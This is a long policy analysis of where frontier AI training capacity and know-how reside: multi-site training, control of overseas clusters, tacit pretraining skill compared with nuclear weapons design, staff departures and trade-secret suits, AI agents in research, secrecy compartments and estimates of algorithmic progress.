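Stargate UK was meant for inference. OpenAI wanted its models to run on British machines for customers who cared about legal jurisdiction, and TechRound lists public services, finance and national security among the examples. But the chips could also have been used for training. If each matched 2.5 H100s, as the B200s in Norway do, the first 8,000 would have needed about 145 days for a run of 10^26 operations, and 31,000 would have needed about 37 days. A government that hosts a site like this has to rely on the owner's intentions, because the hardware would not prevent a large training run.

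### One run in several places

A developer can also divide a run among data centres. Google did this for Gemini Ultra in 2023, and OpenAI did it for GPT-4.5, released in 2025. Microsoft has since built a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin so that one job can run across both.

Training one model across several sites is difficult because the sites must constantly exchange results. With a model the size of Kimi K2, every site might have to send as much data after each step as the weights file holds. That would take about 27 minutes on a 10-gigabit line, while the step itself may last only ten seconds. Large companies deal with this by laying far faster connections. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper method in 2023, called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the sites combine their copies.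 Five hundred ten-second steps last 83 minutes, so the 27-minute transfer could run in the background.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used the method in 2024 to train a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The run showed that training across borders works on ordinary internet connections. But by the usual rule of thumb it took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26, so it is weak evidence about frontier models.

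Suppose a firm does 60% of a 10^26-operation training run in Texas, 30% in Norway and 10% in Indonesia, while a team in London directs it. Most of the computing happens in Texas, but Indonesia's share is still 10^25 operations, about half of what GPT-4 took. If the firm combines the final weights in Norway, the finished model first exists there. The people making the decisions are in London, though none of the computing happens in Britain. A treaty that counted operations separately at each building might count this as three modest runs instead of one large one.

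A firm can also divide training by stage. For example, it could pretrain a model in Texas, then copy the checkpoint to Norway for post-training. The model's most recent training would then have happened in Norway, although most of the computing was done in Texas.

### The building, the chips and the account

Control of a cluster is often split among different parties. One controls the building and its power supply, another owns and administers the chips, and a third holds the account used to schedule jobs. At the Norwegian site, CoreWeave appears to rent a building from the data-centre company Bulk Infrastructure, and it owns the chips. Its customer, possibly OpenAI, would hold the account.

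The host state usually owns none of these but has legal power over the building. It can refuse planning permission, and it can stop a run by cutting off the electricity or sending the police to seize the machines. Using the cluster is harder, because the parent firm's code and weights are probably encrypted and the firm can cancel its staff's logins. A government with skilled engineers could wipe the seized machines and install its own software, but it would lack the firm's model and the manufacturer's help with repairs.

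The cloud provider controls the chips day to day. Within the limits of its contract, it can suspend a customer's account, disconnect the machines or rent them to someone else. CoreWeave and Oracle are American companies, so the US government could order them to suspend an account in Norway or Indonesia without involving either country's government.

The parent firm holds the account. It decides which employees can log in, how many chips each team gets and whose jobs run first, and it can move work to another country if a site becomes inconvenient. Google and Meta also own many of the chips their laboratories use, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly hold only the account and depend on a provider for the rest. An overseas office usually has only the logins that the parent grants it.

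The same arrangement occurs in the United States. Core42, a subsidiary of G42, has chips equal to about 72,000 H100s in buildings it leases in New York State, and G42 is probably the user. Counting by location adds these chips to the American total. The Emirati company decides what they compute, but the American government could have their electricity cut off.

Even a host state may struggle to learn what the clusters on its territory are doing. Epoch's analysts can often estimate a site's computing power by counting the cooling fans in satellite images, but they frequently cannot tell who is using it, because cloud companies and their customers keep their deals secret. A government could learn about as much from planning permits and electricity bills. Norway's government, for example, would need records from the cloud provider or the customer to find out whether a machine there was answering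 users' questions or training a new model.

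## What is pretraining know-how, and does it live in people or in the firm?

CoreWeave's site in Norway has enough chips to repeat GPT-4's training run in under two weeks, but the engineers there would also have to know how to train a model that large. No firm can afford many failed runs, because each one ties up tens of thousands of chips for weeks. A pretraining team therefore does much of its work before the run starts, and spends the run watching for problems.

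### Predicting a large run from small ones

The team begins by training many small models with the recipe it plans to use for the large one. It records each model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows, so the team can estimate the large model's loss before training it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the part of the loss that further training can remove is 1.00 after 10^20 operations, 0.80 after 10^21 and 0.64 after 10^22. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.8. A run of 10^26 operations is four more tenfold steps away, so the team would expect

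0.64 × 0.8^4 ≈ 0.26.

Together, the three small runs need about 1/9,000 of the large run's operations. A thousand H100 chips could finish the biggest of the three in about seven hours but would need eight years for the large run. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had used this kind of forecast to predict parts of GPT-4's performance from runs with no more than 1/1,000 of the compute.

The forecast is only as accurate as the training settings behind it. One of the most important settings is the learning rate, which determines how far the training algorithm moves the weights at each step. The best value for a small model is often wrong for a large one. In 2020 OpenAI researchers fitted curves which implied that developers should spend extra compute mainly on bigger models. Two years later a Google DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on far more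 text than was usual at the time. It beat an earlier DeepMind model that had four times as many weights and had used about the same compute. Hoffmann's team traced part of the disagreement to how the OpenAI researchers had scheduled the learning rate in their small runs, a seemingly minor choice that had encouraged several companies to build oversized models.

The team chooses its training data by similar trials. It trains small models on different mixtures of web pages, books and code, and then has to judge whether the mixture that works best at small scale will still work best with ten thousand times the compute.

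### Finding out what has gone wrong

A chip that stops working during the run is fairly easy to deal with, because the software reports it. Other faults produce no error message. A chip can return a wrong number and keep running, and Google said in 2023 that it expected this to affect the training of its largest Gemini model every week or two. Engineers catch such chips by repeating calculations and comparing the answers. ByteDance engineers, who trained models on more than 10,000 chips, found that a few slightly slow machines were holding back all the others, and wrote software to identify the slow ones.

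Sometimes the loss jumps during training. The cause could be a bad batch of data, a learning rate that is too high, a faulty chip or a mistake in the code, and these can look the same on a chart. When Meta trained OPT-175B in 2021 and 2022, its engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. If the loss diverged, they went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. Someone had to decide how far back to go and how much to lower the rate while about a thousand chips sat idle.

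OpenAI staff who worked on GPT-4.5 gave another example in a company podcast in April 2025. They had been investigating several faults that seemed unrelated, but most came from one rare bug in a standard function for adding up numbers, which few of the engineers had suspected.

### What the team writes down

A training team records much of its work. Its code specifies every operation the chips perform, and its logs record what happened at each step. Some of this is public. Meta published the OPT engineers' logbook of more than 100 pages. In 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published a manual of more than 200 pages based on training a small model on 384 H100s.

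Researchers also turn judgement into formulas. In 2022, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues showed how to set up models so that the best learning rate for a small one also works for a large one. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The search took about 7% as much compute as pretraining the larger model. Anyone who reads their paper can do the same, without the years of trial and error an engineer would once have needed.

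Records preserve what a team did better than why they did it. The OPT logbook shows that the engineers lowered the learning rate on a particular day, but readers still have to judge whether instability in their own run needs the same change or will soon pass. People mostly learn to judge this by watching many runs, preferably alongside someone who has watched more.

### Tacit knowledge and the atomic bomb

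Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this sort of skill tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." One of his examples was the cyclist, who stays upright by steering into each wobble. Physics gives an exact rule for how sharply to turn at a given speed and lean, but cyclists don't know the rule, and learning it would not help a beginner. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, uses a definition from the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who describe tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and that perhaps nobody can.

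MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, their skill would die with them, and a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb with the help of textbooks but not of experienced colleagues. On this argument, nuclear weapons can to a degree be uninvented, despite the common view that they can't, and a ban on nuclear tests might start the process even without disarmament.

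Mackenzie and Spinardi's main evidence is the history of attempts to copy the first American bomb, which they describe in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Although Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the project top priority, the copy took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

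This case is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country ruined by war, and nobody can say how much of the four years was due to missing skill. Britain is a stronger case, because it also took longer than the original project and ended up with a noticeably different design, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

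MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at the two main American weapons laboratories. The laboratories simulated explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines, but the designers insisted that these did not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country were fully experienced designers, and their number was shrinking as they retired. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that a state willing to take short cuts might still build a crude device fairly quickly. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats skill as one part of a larger system, and describes lasting disarmament as the unravelling of materials, skills and institutions together.

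### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI engineers can practise much more easily than bomb designers under a test ban, who can't find out whether a new design works. An engineer with a few hundred chips can train a small model overnight and, if it fails, try again in the morning. But she can't practise this way on faults that appear only when tens of thousands of chips run together. If a treaty capped training compute, the skill of running very large clusters might fade much as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected bomb design to fade, while the skill of training small models would stay in daily use.

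Pretraining know-how is also easier to copy than the skill of making weapons. A machinist who shapes a bomb component uses skill that no drawing contains, whereas a training program runs the same way on a second cluster of the same kind. The team's experience therefore passes into the firm's software quite quickly. In the podcast about GPT-4.5, Alex Paino, who led part of the pretraining work, guessed that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4 with the tools OpenAI had by then. GPT-4.5 had taken a large part of the company about two years. His guess was offhand, but it suggests that know-how about the previous generation of models is largely in the firm's software, while the people working on the next generation still hold much of the new know-how.

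Several groups have also rebuilt the skill without a frontier firm behind them. DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund set up in 2023, trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 chips in about two months and published a detailed account of its methods. Its engineers had public papers and their own trial and error, and nobody has shown that an insider helped them. A country that missed three or four years of practice would therefore not be shut out permanently if it had good engineers and enough chips.

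### How much one employee knows

In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Redwood's head Buck Shlegeris estimated the value of inside information. He imagined choosing between a job at a frontier company and a crystal ball that shows everything an outsider will know some months from now. He thought the job's information was worth about two and a half months of foresight. The company employees he asked gave a similar figure, though he did not run a proper survey.

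He thought that a technical employee learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't, even though companies close some projects to most of their staff. He also doubted that companies have much "secret sauce", since models with published weights are not far behind the closed ones. But OpenAI had models that reason step by step for about ten months before it released one, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the lesson of Chinchilla before DeepMind published it.

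These estimates measure something narrower than know-how. Shlegeris was asking which information would help him make AI safer, and he ranked new training methods last. He also noted that open-model developers probably distilled their models partly from closed ones, so their methods may lag further behind than their results. One reader replied that a person would learn less from seeing all of a company's documents than from running experiments there and asking questions of others who had run them. Another thought that open models trail by a wider margin outside coding and similar tasks.

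The reply about experiments comes closest to what Polanyi meant. A leaked document may save a rival two and a half months, but the rival would still lack an engineer who has rescued three failing large runs. Ross Taylor, a former Meta researcher, said in June 2026 that building a language model is closer to engineering than to research. If so, much of the skill is getting hundreds of known things right at once, and losing the people who can do that would hurt a firm more than losing any single secret.

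### When people leave

Mistral, a French company, began with people who left the overseas offices of American firms. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked in Meta's Paris laboratory on the first Llama model, which Meta released in February 2023. That spring they founded Mistral with Arthur Mensch, who came from Google DeepMind's Paris office. They raised €105 million in June and released their first model in September. It had 7 billion weights and outperformed a version of Meta's newer Llama 2 that was almost twice its size. Several other Llama authors joined them.

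The founders could do this because the Paris group had taken part in building a whole model. They had no cluster, so they rented one, and thanked CoreWeave's staff for helping to run it around the clock. A 7-billion-weight model is also far from the frontier. Mistral is therefore good evidence that a team can leave an overseas office knowing how to train a model, but weaker evidence that this holds for the largest models.

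OpenAI opened its Zurich office with three researchers from Google DeepMind, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai. About seven months after OpenAI announced the office, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had hired all three. They specialized in teaching models to interpret images and had worked together for years, so Meta got a team with habits and shared experience that no member could have brought alone. OpenAI kept its weights, code and clusters, which the researchers could not take with them.

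The law where people work affects how soon they can use their skill elsewhere. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a rival for a time after leaving. Since 2024 its ban has also covered agreements signed in other places, though a foreign court need not follow it. Britain enforces reasonable ones, and Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to paid noncompetes of up to a year. Know-how can therefore be easier to protect in a London office than in a San Francisco one.

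### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

Companies in California rely more on trade-secret law. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had stolen trade secrets by hiring xAI's staff. Eight xAI employees had left for OpenAI at around the same time. Federal judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because it described no misconduct by OpenAI itself. Two of the engineers had copied source code to their own devices, but Lin found nothing to suggest that OpenAI had asked them to, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*.

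xAI tried again with a narrower claim. One of the two engineers, Xuechen Li, had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him, and xAI said that he had disclosed its post-training methods for the Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports, she considered questions about past projects a routine part of hiring, and thought that a ruling for xAI could expose any employer who asked them.

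Trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler explains the reasoning in commentary collected under Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. xAI had to allege that OpenAI did something active to acquire its secrets. It alleged only that OpenAI listened, which would not be enough even if Li had revealed them. Tishler contrasts this with Apple's July suit against OpenAI. Apple alleges that a former engineer got into its network folders after leaving, and that OpenAI's hardware chief, who also came from Apple, told candidates to bring parts to interviews. Apple has not yet proved any of this.

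The xAI case ended before the court had to consider how a firm could prove that a rival had used its methods. Tishler discusses this problem in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Proving such use is likely to be hard, because a finished model shows few traces of how its developers trained it.

Employers can sue far more easily over files than over what a departing employee has learned. Tishler cites an earlier California ruling that a worker may use her own knowledge for a new employer, in a case Apple won as the defendant. The firm owns the code and the logbooks, but in practice it cannot stop an engineer who leaves from using her ability to recognise a failing run.

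### Does a team that does one stage have the whole skill?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) lists the steps in improving a model. Researchers design a change, write tests to measure it, build the software to try it at scale, look for faults during training and merge successful changes into the main run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others. An overseas team that designs changes may never have watched a frontier run, and an overseas post-training team receives the pretrained weights as a finished file.

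Companies have reasons to keep teams apart, including protecting trade secrets. The lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, in *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, advise AI firms to let employees see only the data, code and systems that their jobs require. A team with access to fewer systems learns less of the whole process, and a firm worried about a particular country could limit the access of its office there.

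Whether a team has all the skills for pretraining depends more on its mix of people than on its size. Ten people who between them have handled data, training software, large clusters and failures during training runs could probably train a respectable model elsewhere. A hundred experts in image recognition would have to learn the other skills or hire people who have them. They would still be well ahead of beginners, because they have worked close to a large run and know roughly which skills they lack and who has them. People on the British atomic bomb project had similar partial experience, which helped but did not make the work quick.

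To settle this, a government would have to do more than count researchers and ask what each team in the office does, and whether any of its members have taken a large training run from start to finish.

### When AI agents do part of the work

Since the start of 2026, coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, have taken over part of this work. In its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that agents had completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of this improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that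 involved monitoring training runs but only about 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

Engineers used to learn how to monitor a training run by working long nights beside a colleague. Monitoring is now among the tasks that AI agents do best, although much of what researchers delegate to them is probably routine monitoring rather than diagnosing unusual faults.

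Pretraining skill passes from engineers to the firm in stages. To get good results from an agent, an engineer has to explain what to check and what to do when a check fails. Her instructions and corrections stay in the firm's files, along with a log of what the agent tried and whether it worked. The firm can train its next model on these records, which stores part of her skill in the weights, where any colleague with access can use it after she has left.

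Researchers are already getting some of their help from agents instead of colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold open sessions where researchers could bring experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents became good at fixing problems with the company's internal systems, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. Questions on one of the main internal help channels also fell. A newcomer in an overseas office who would once have learned from an experienced engineer may now learn from a tool that the parent company runs and can switch off. Access can also end by government order, as it did overnight in June for Anthropic's foreign employees, who lost its newest models.

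Agents can also spread know-how more widely. Anyone can buy a coding agent from OpenAI or Anthropic, and some capable models have published weights, so a small group with chips can now get help that only an experienced colleague could have given a few years ago. An engineer who resigns keeps her general skill and can rent a similar agent, but she loses the version that has access to her old employer's code, logs and records of past mistakes.

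Fewer people may learn the skill if beginners no longer spend years fixing broken runs. The American weapons designers faced the same kind of problem when they had few successors, and told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their computer programs could not make up for a lack of judgement. In November, OpenAI's researchers made a similar complaint about agents. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention, and people still chose what to work on.

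That division of labour is also changing. The OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. One of them had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last. If it doesn't, the ability to rebuild a frontier model will depend less on where experienced engineers live and more on who can run a strong enough agent on enough chips.

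## How far do research ideas go without the firm's compute?

A research idea's value outside the firm depends on the skill and chips available there, whether the idea came from a person or a coding agent.

Meta's Llama 3 uses an idea that fits in one line of algebra. Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers to the next, and training becomes unstable if the numbers grow or shrink too much along the way. Designers used to prevent this by subtracting the list's average from every number and dividing the result by the list's standard deviation, a measure of spread. In 2019 Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich, at the University of Edinburgh, proposed RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides each number by the list's root mean square. For the list 3, 4, 0, 0, the average of the squares is 6.25, its square root is 2.5, and the new list is 1.2, 1.6, 0, 0.

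A programmer can add RMSNorm to a model in minutes, but someone still has to decide whether to apply it before or after each layer, choose a learning rate to go with it, and recognise when a training run is unstable for some other reason. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) describe a similar difficulty with a much older idea in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to train transformers with stochastic gradient descent, a standard textbook method, and found it nearly impossible to scale up with batches of more than 128 examples. Another group had already found settings that made it perform nearly as well as the usual method, but few people know those settings.

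### Where a firm's ideas are

To keep an idea secret, a firm has to find every place it already exists. A new training recipe may be in code on several laptops, a design document, a chat thread, a slide for executives and the memory of everyone who worked on it. For a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts worried more about people than about hacking. The study lists 44 ways an attacker could get at a firm's ideas. Six of these, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and coaxing a secret out of a researcher in friendly conversation, are not in RAND's earlier list for weights.

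Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. The transformer can be explained in a conversation, whereas a complicated training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which gives it some protection. A firm therefore can't protect only a few bulky secrets. It also can't limit most methods to a handful of people, because engineers all over the company need them to do their jobs.

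This is why the RAND study makes compartments its central principle. A compartment is a named group of people, with their documents and systems, and nobody outside it sees a particular idea. The firm accepts that some leaks will happen and limits how many people know the whole of anything. The study sets out five levels of protection, as RAND's study of weights did. At the second, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. The third adds written access lists, code names, separate confidentiality agreements and software that monitors what passes between compartments. The fourth is meant to withstand most operations by leading state intelligence services. It cuts research machines off from the internet and requires two people to be present whenever anyone handles the most sensitive material.

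All this rests on the participants' expert judgement of whether each kind of attack was feasible, and nobody counted how often ideas had actually leaked. The study also leaves firms to decide which ideas deserve protection, so it is a guide to what the drawbacks of secrecy would be, but it provides little evidence of how secretive the firms now are.

### What compartments would mean for an overseas office

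The second level would barely affect a London office. At the third, its researchers would lose access to internal pages they now open freely, and could no longer use their own phones or laptops for research. The firm might tell the London office everything about how a model handles images but nothing about the next pretraining recipe.

The fourth level would change the office much more. Staff could work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and the firm would restrict international travel, which would make it harder to work with the half of the team in California. The secure rooms would have no wireless internet. The firm would also ban AI coding assistants that run off-site, which would rule out an overseas office's usual assistants because they normally run on the parent's servers abroad. The firm could presumably avoid this by installing a model in London, but it would then have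 another copy of the weights to guard.

Internal AI assistants have also created a new way for information to leak out of compartments. Security staff at frontier companies told the RAND team that an assistant with access to the whole codebase can show users information they aren't authorized to see.

How much an office holds under such a system depends on how the firm divides its research into compartments. If the London office has one piece of a method and San Francisco has the rest, London can't rebuild the method alone. If the firm puts an entire compartment in London, few people at headquarters may know the idea, and the parent depends on its office for it. The second arrangement is plausible for a firm such as Google DeepMind, which has so many senior researchers in Britain. A host government could not tell which arrangement it had from the office's size or job advertisements.

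### How many chips it takes to find an idea

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop the ideas in two well-documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3. He listed 36 pretraining methods that the two models or their predecessors used. For each method, he added up the operations used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, and noted the hardware.

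About half of the methods needed less hardware than eight H100 chips, which fit in one server. About half also needed fewer operations than the roughly 10^21 OpenAI used to train GPT-2. At 40% of top speed, eight H100s would perform 10^21 operations in under four days. The table shows how long the same server would need to run all the published experiments for six methods from Barnett's list.

| Method | What it does | Country | Operations | Time on eight H100s |
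|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic network design | US | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| Rotary position embedding (2021) | Tells the model where each word stands | China | 1 × 10^20 | 8 hours |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers in range | UK | 1.4 × 10^20 | 12 hours |
| Chinchilla rule (2022) | Balances model size and data | UK, US | 1 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Saves memory when the model runs | China | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.5 years |
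| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains the model to predict several words ahead | US, France | 3.9 × 10^23 | 4 years |

A university department could have afforded the first three. For the others, an overseas office would need its parent's cluster or a large cloud budget. Nine of the 36 methods used almost no computation but a great many chips at once, because they speed up large clusters and can't be tested on small ones. One of these, from 2021, used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

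These figures probably understate the compute the work required. Researchers publish the experiments that succeeded, and Barnett could not count the failures or the later work that proved a method at full size. The list also leaves out post-training and anything OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept secret. But researchers with plenty of chips use more than they need, and a team with fewer might have found the same ideas using less compute. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. His conclusion that limits on compute would not stop new ideas fits MIRI's case for restricting research as well, but he published the full list, so anyone can check it.

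Compute use is also rising, and among methods that used a meaningful amount, it grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the typical new method in 2028 to need about a thousand H100s and 10^24 operations. A spare server in a London office would then be of little use for this kind of research, though a thousand chips is still a small cluster by frontier standards.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

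Learning whether an idea works in a frontier run takes resources beyond those needed to come up with it. Scher cites an interview in which Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer said that many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues measured how much an idea's value can change with the size of the experiment.

One study measured improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method reduces the operations needed to match an old method's performance. The researchers trained small models, changed one component at a time, and found that most changes gave a gain of less than 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together suggested that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries a running summary, but the measured figure was 7.9. An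 engineer who leaves with a list of five improvements therefore gets less from combining them than their separate gains suggest.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. They estimated it at about 77 times with the compute typical of 2017 and about 350 times with that of 2023. The Chinchilla rule also became more useful with scale. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for 88% of the efficiency gains that the researchers could reconstruct. Most later refinements to the transformer, including RMSNorm, gave about the same benefit at every size.

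The estimates for 2023 extend the curves far beyond the experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million weights. Frontier models have hundreds of billions or more. Changing the difference in slope between the two designs by 25% in either direction changed the exact multiples, but the two ideas still accounted for most of the gain. Part of the gap may exist because few people have tried to get the best out of an LSTM in recent years. The experiments also stop at methods from 2023 and don't cover reinforcement learning.

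If the pattern holds, an idea loses value when it leaves the firm, because a design that cuts a frontier developer's compute by a factor of hundreds cuts it by a factor of only eight for someone with a small server. Gundlach and colleagues add that a good idea might look useless or even harmful in a small test, and someone with only a small machine would then discard it.

An office with good research ideas can still depend on its parent company's compute to find out which ones work. DeepMind needed about 10^23 operations for Chinchilla, which corrected the scaling curves that OpenAI had drawn from smaller models. Its researchers in London could do this because Google had the chips. The transformer needed far less compute, since its inventors could see the improvement on a single machine with eight chips. Scher notes that it is not publicly known how much a shortage of compute holds back research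 at the leading firms.

### Compute or method at the frontier?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading firms owe their position to better methods or just to more chips. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They then fitted an equation of this form:

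log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + company + remainder

The period term captures methods that everyone adopted at around the same time, the company term captures the "secret sauce", and the remainder captures whatever is specific to one model. Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, so a model that scored 50% would be expected to reach about 69%.

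Compute explained only about a third of the differences in score across all the models, but far more of the performance of the best ones. It accounted for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the earliest period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last period, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute. The researchers put the share at the frontier at 80–90% and concluded that no firm or country is likely to stay ahead without a growing supply of chips.

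Methods mattered much more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of about 15% fell fiftyfold in the period studied, with shared progress and company methods contributing about equally. An office that lost its parent's cluster could hope to do well with models of this size. However, the comparison overstates the efficiency of some firms. Microsoft came out about 60 times as efficient as a typical small developer, but its small Phi models learned partly from text written by larger OpenAI models, and the equation leaves out the compute used for those larger models.

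Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first-named researcher on the 2020 study that Chinchilla corrected, has since given a very different account. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories should limit themselves according to pretraining loss. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He also wrote that outsiders' estimates of training compute had usually been too high.

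backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, passed on a clarification that the 10^26 figure includes post-training. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, to have used more.

Mertens and colleagues are partly measuring something different from Kaplan. Their equation explains why some models score higher than others, while Kaplan was describing growth over time at one company. A method that every firm adopts at once counts in full toward that growth, but it raises all the firms' models together, so it explains few of the differences between them, even if it is very valuable. In the data, shared progress made compute go 7.5 times as far, yet accounted for only 3–10% of the variation in scores.

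The dates matter too. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they could not count the compute used for reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kaplan argued against the OpenAI proposal on the grounds that reinforcement learning now drives the gains and pretraining loss doesn't reflect it.

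When an idea works better at scale, the gain can be credited to either the idea or the added compute. Suppose a firm adopts a new design and triples its compute in the same year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies work out the year's gain by asking how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the new model. With his invented numbers, the new model takes 3 × 10^25 operations, the old methods would have needed 10^26, and the firm reports a threefold algorithmic gain. Some of that gain appeared only because the run was bigger, and a regression on compute would attribute much of it to scale. Davidson thinks the distortion is small if firms measure every few months.

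This does not fully settle the disagreement. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations for GPT-4.5. A 2026 Claude model that advanced the frontier on fewer than 10^26 would have used less than a fortieth of that. If the estimate is right, better methods have made up for at least a 40-fold difference in compute in under two years, perhaps with help from larger models used as teachers. If it is much too high, the 88% is too high as well. Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated their analysis without the outside estimates, but this also excluded several of the leading closed models. For 2026, Kaplan's account looks closer to the truth.

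An office with good research ideas still needs the parent's chips. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A firm can train its final model with little compute because it has already used a great deal on experiments. Neither the 10^26 figure nor the data on the 809 models includes the compute used for experiments.

### Two years of sixfold gains

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put many tests on one scale and estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed level about sixfold a year. Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations today. A developer with the latest methods could match it next year with

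10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

and the year after with

10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24.

On the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 H100s, the run would shrink from 289 days to 48 and then to 8. After both reductions, CoreWeave's site in Norway could do the run in under two days, compared with 57 now.

Other estimates differ greatly. Ho's earlier work found a halving every eight months from 2012 to 2023, or about a threefold improvement a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 times a year, based on the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 and including post-training.

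| Yearly gain | Source | Operations after two years | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 32 days |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 8 days |
| 16 times | MIRI, low estimate | 3.9 × 10^23 | 27 hours |
| 60 times | MIRI, high estimate | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2 hours |

At the sixfold rate, after a little under four years of progress, a single server with eight H100s could match today's 10^26 model in a year's work. That is almost certainly too optimistic for a small developer, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest gains shrink as compute shrinks, so the sixfold rate would not hold all the way down to one server. The frontier will also have advanced by then. Still, because of gains like these, some treaty drafts restrict research as well as compute, though research is harder to monitor.

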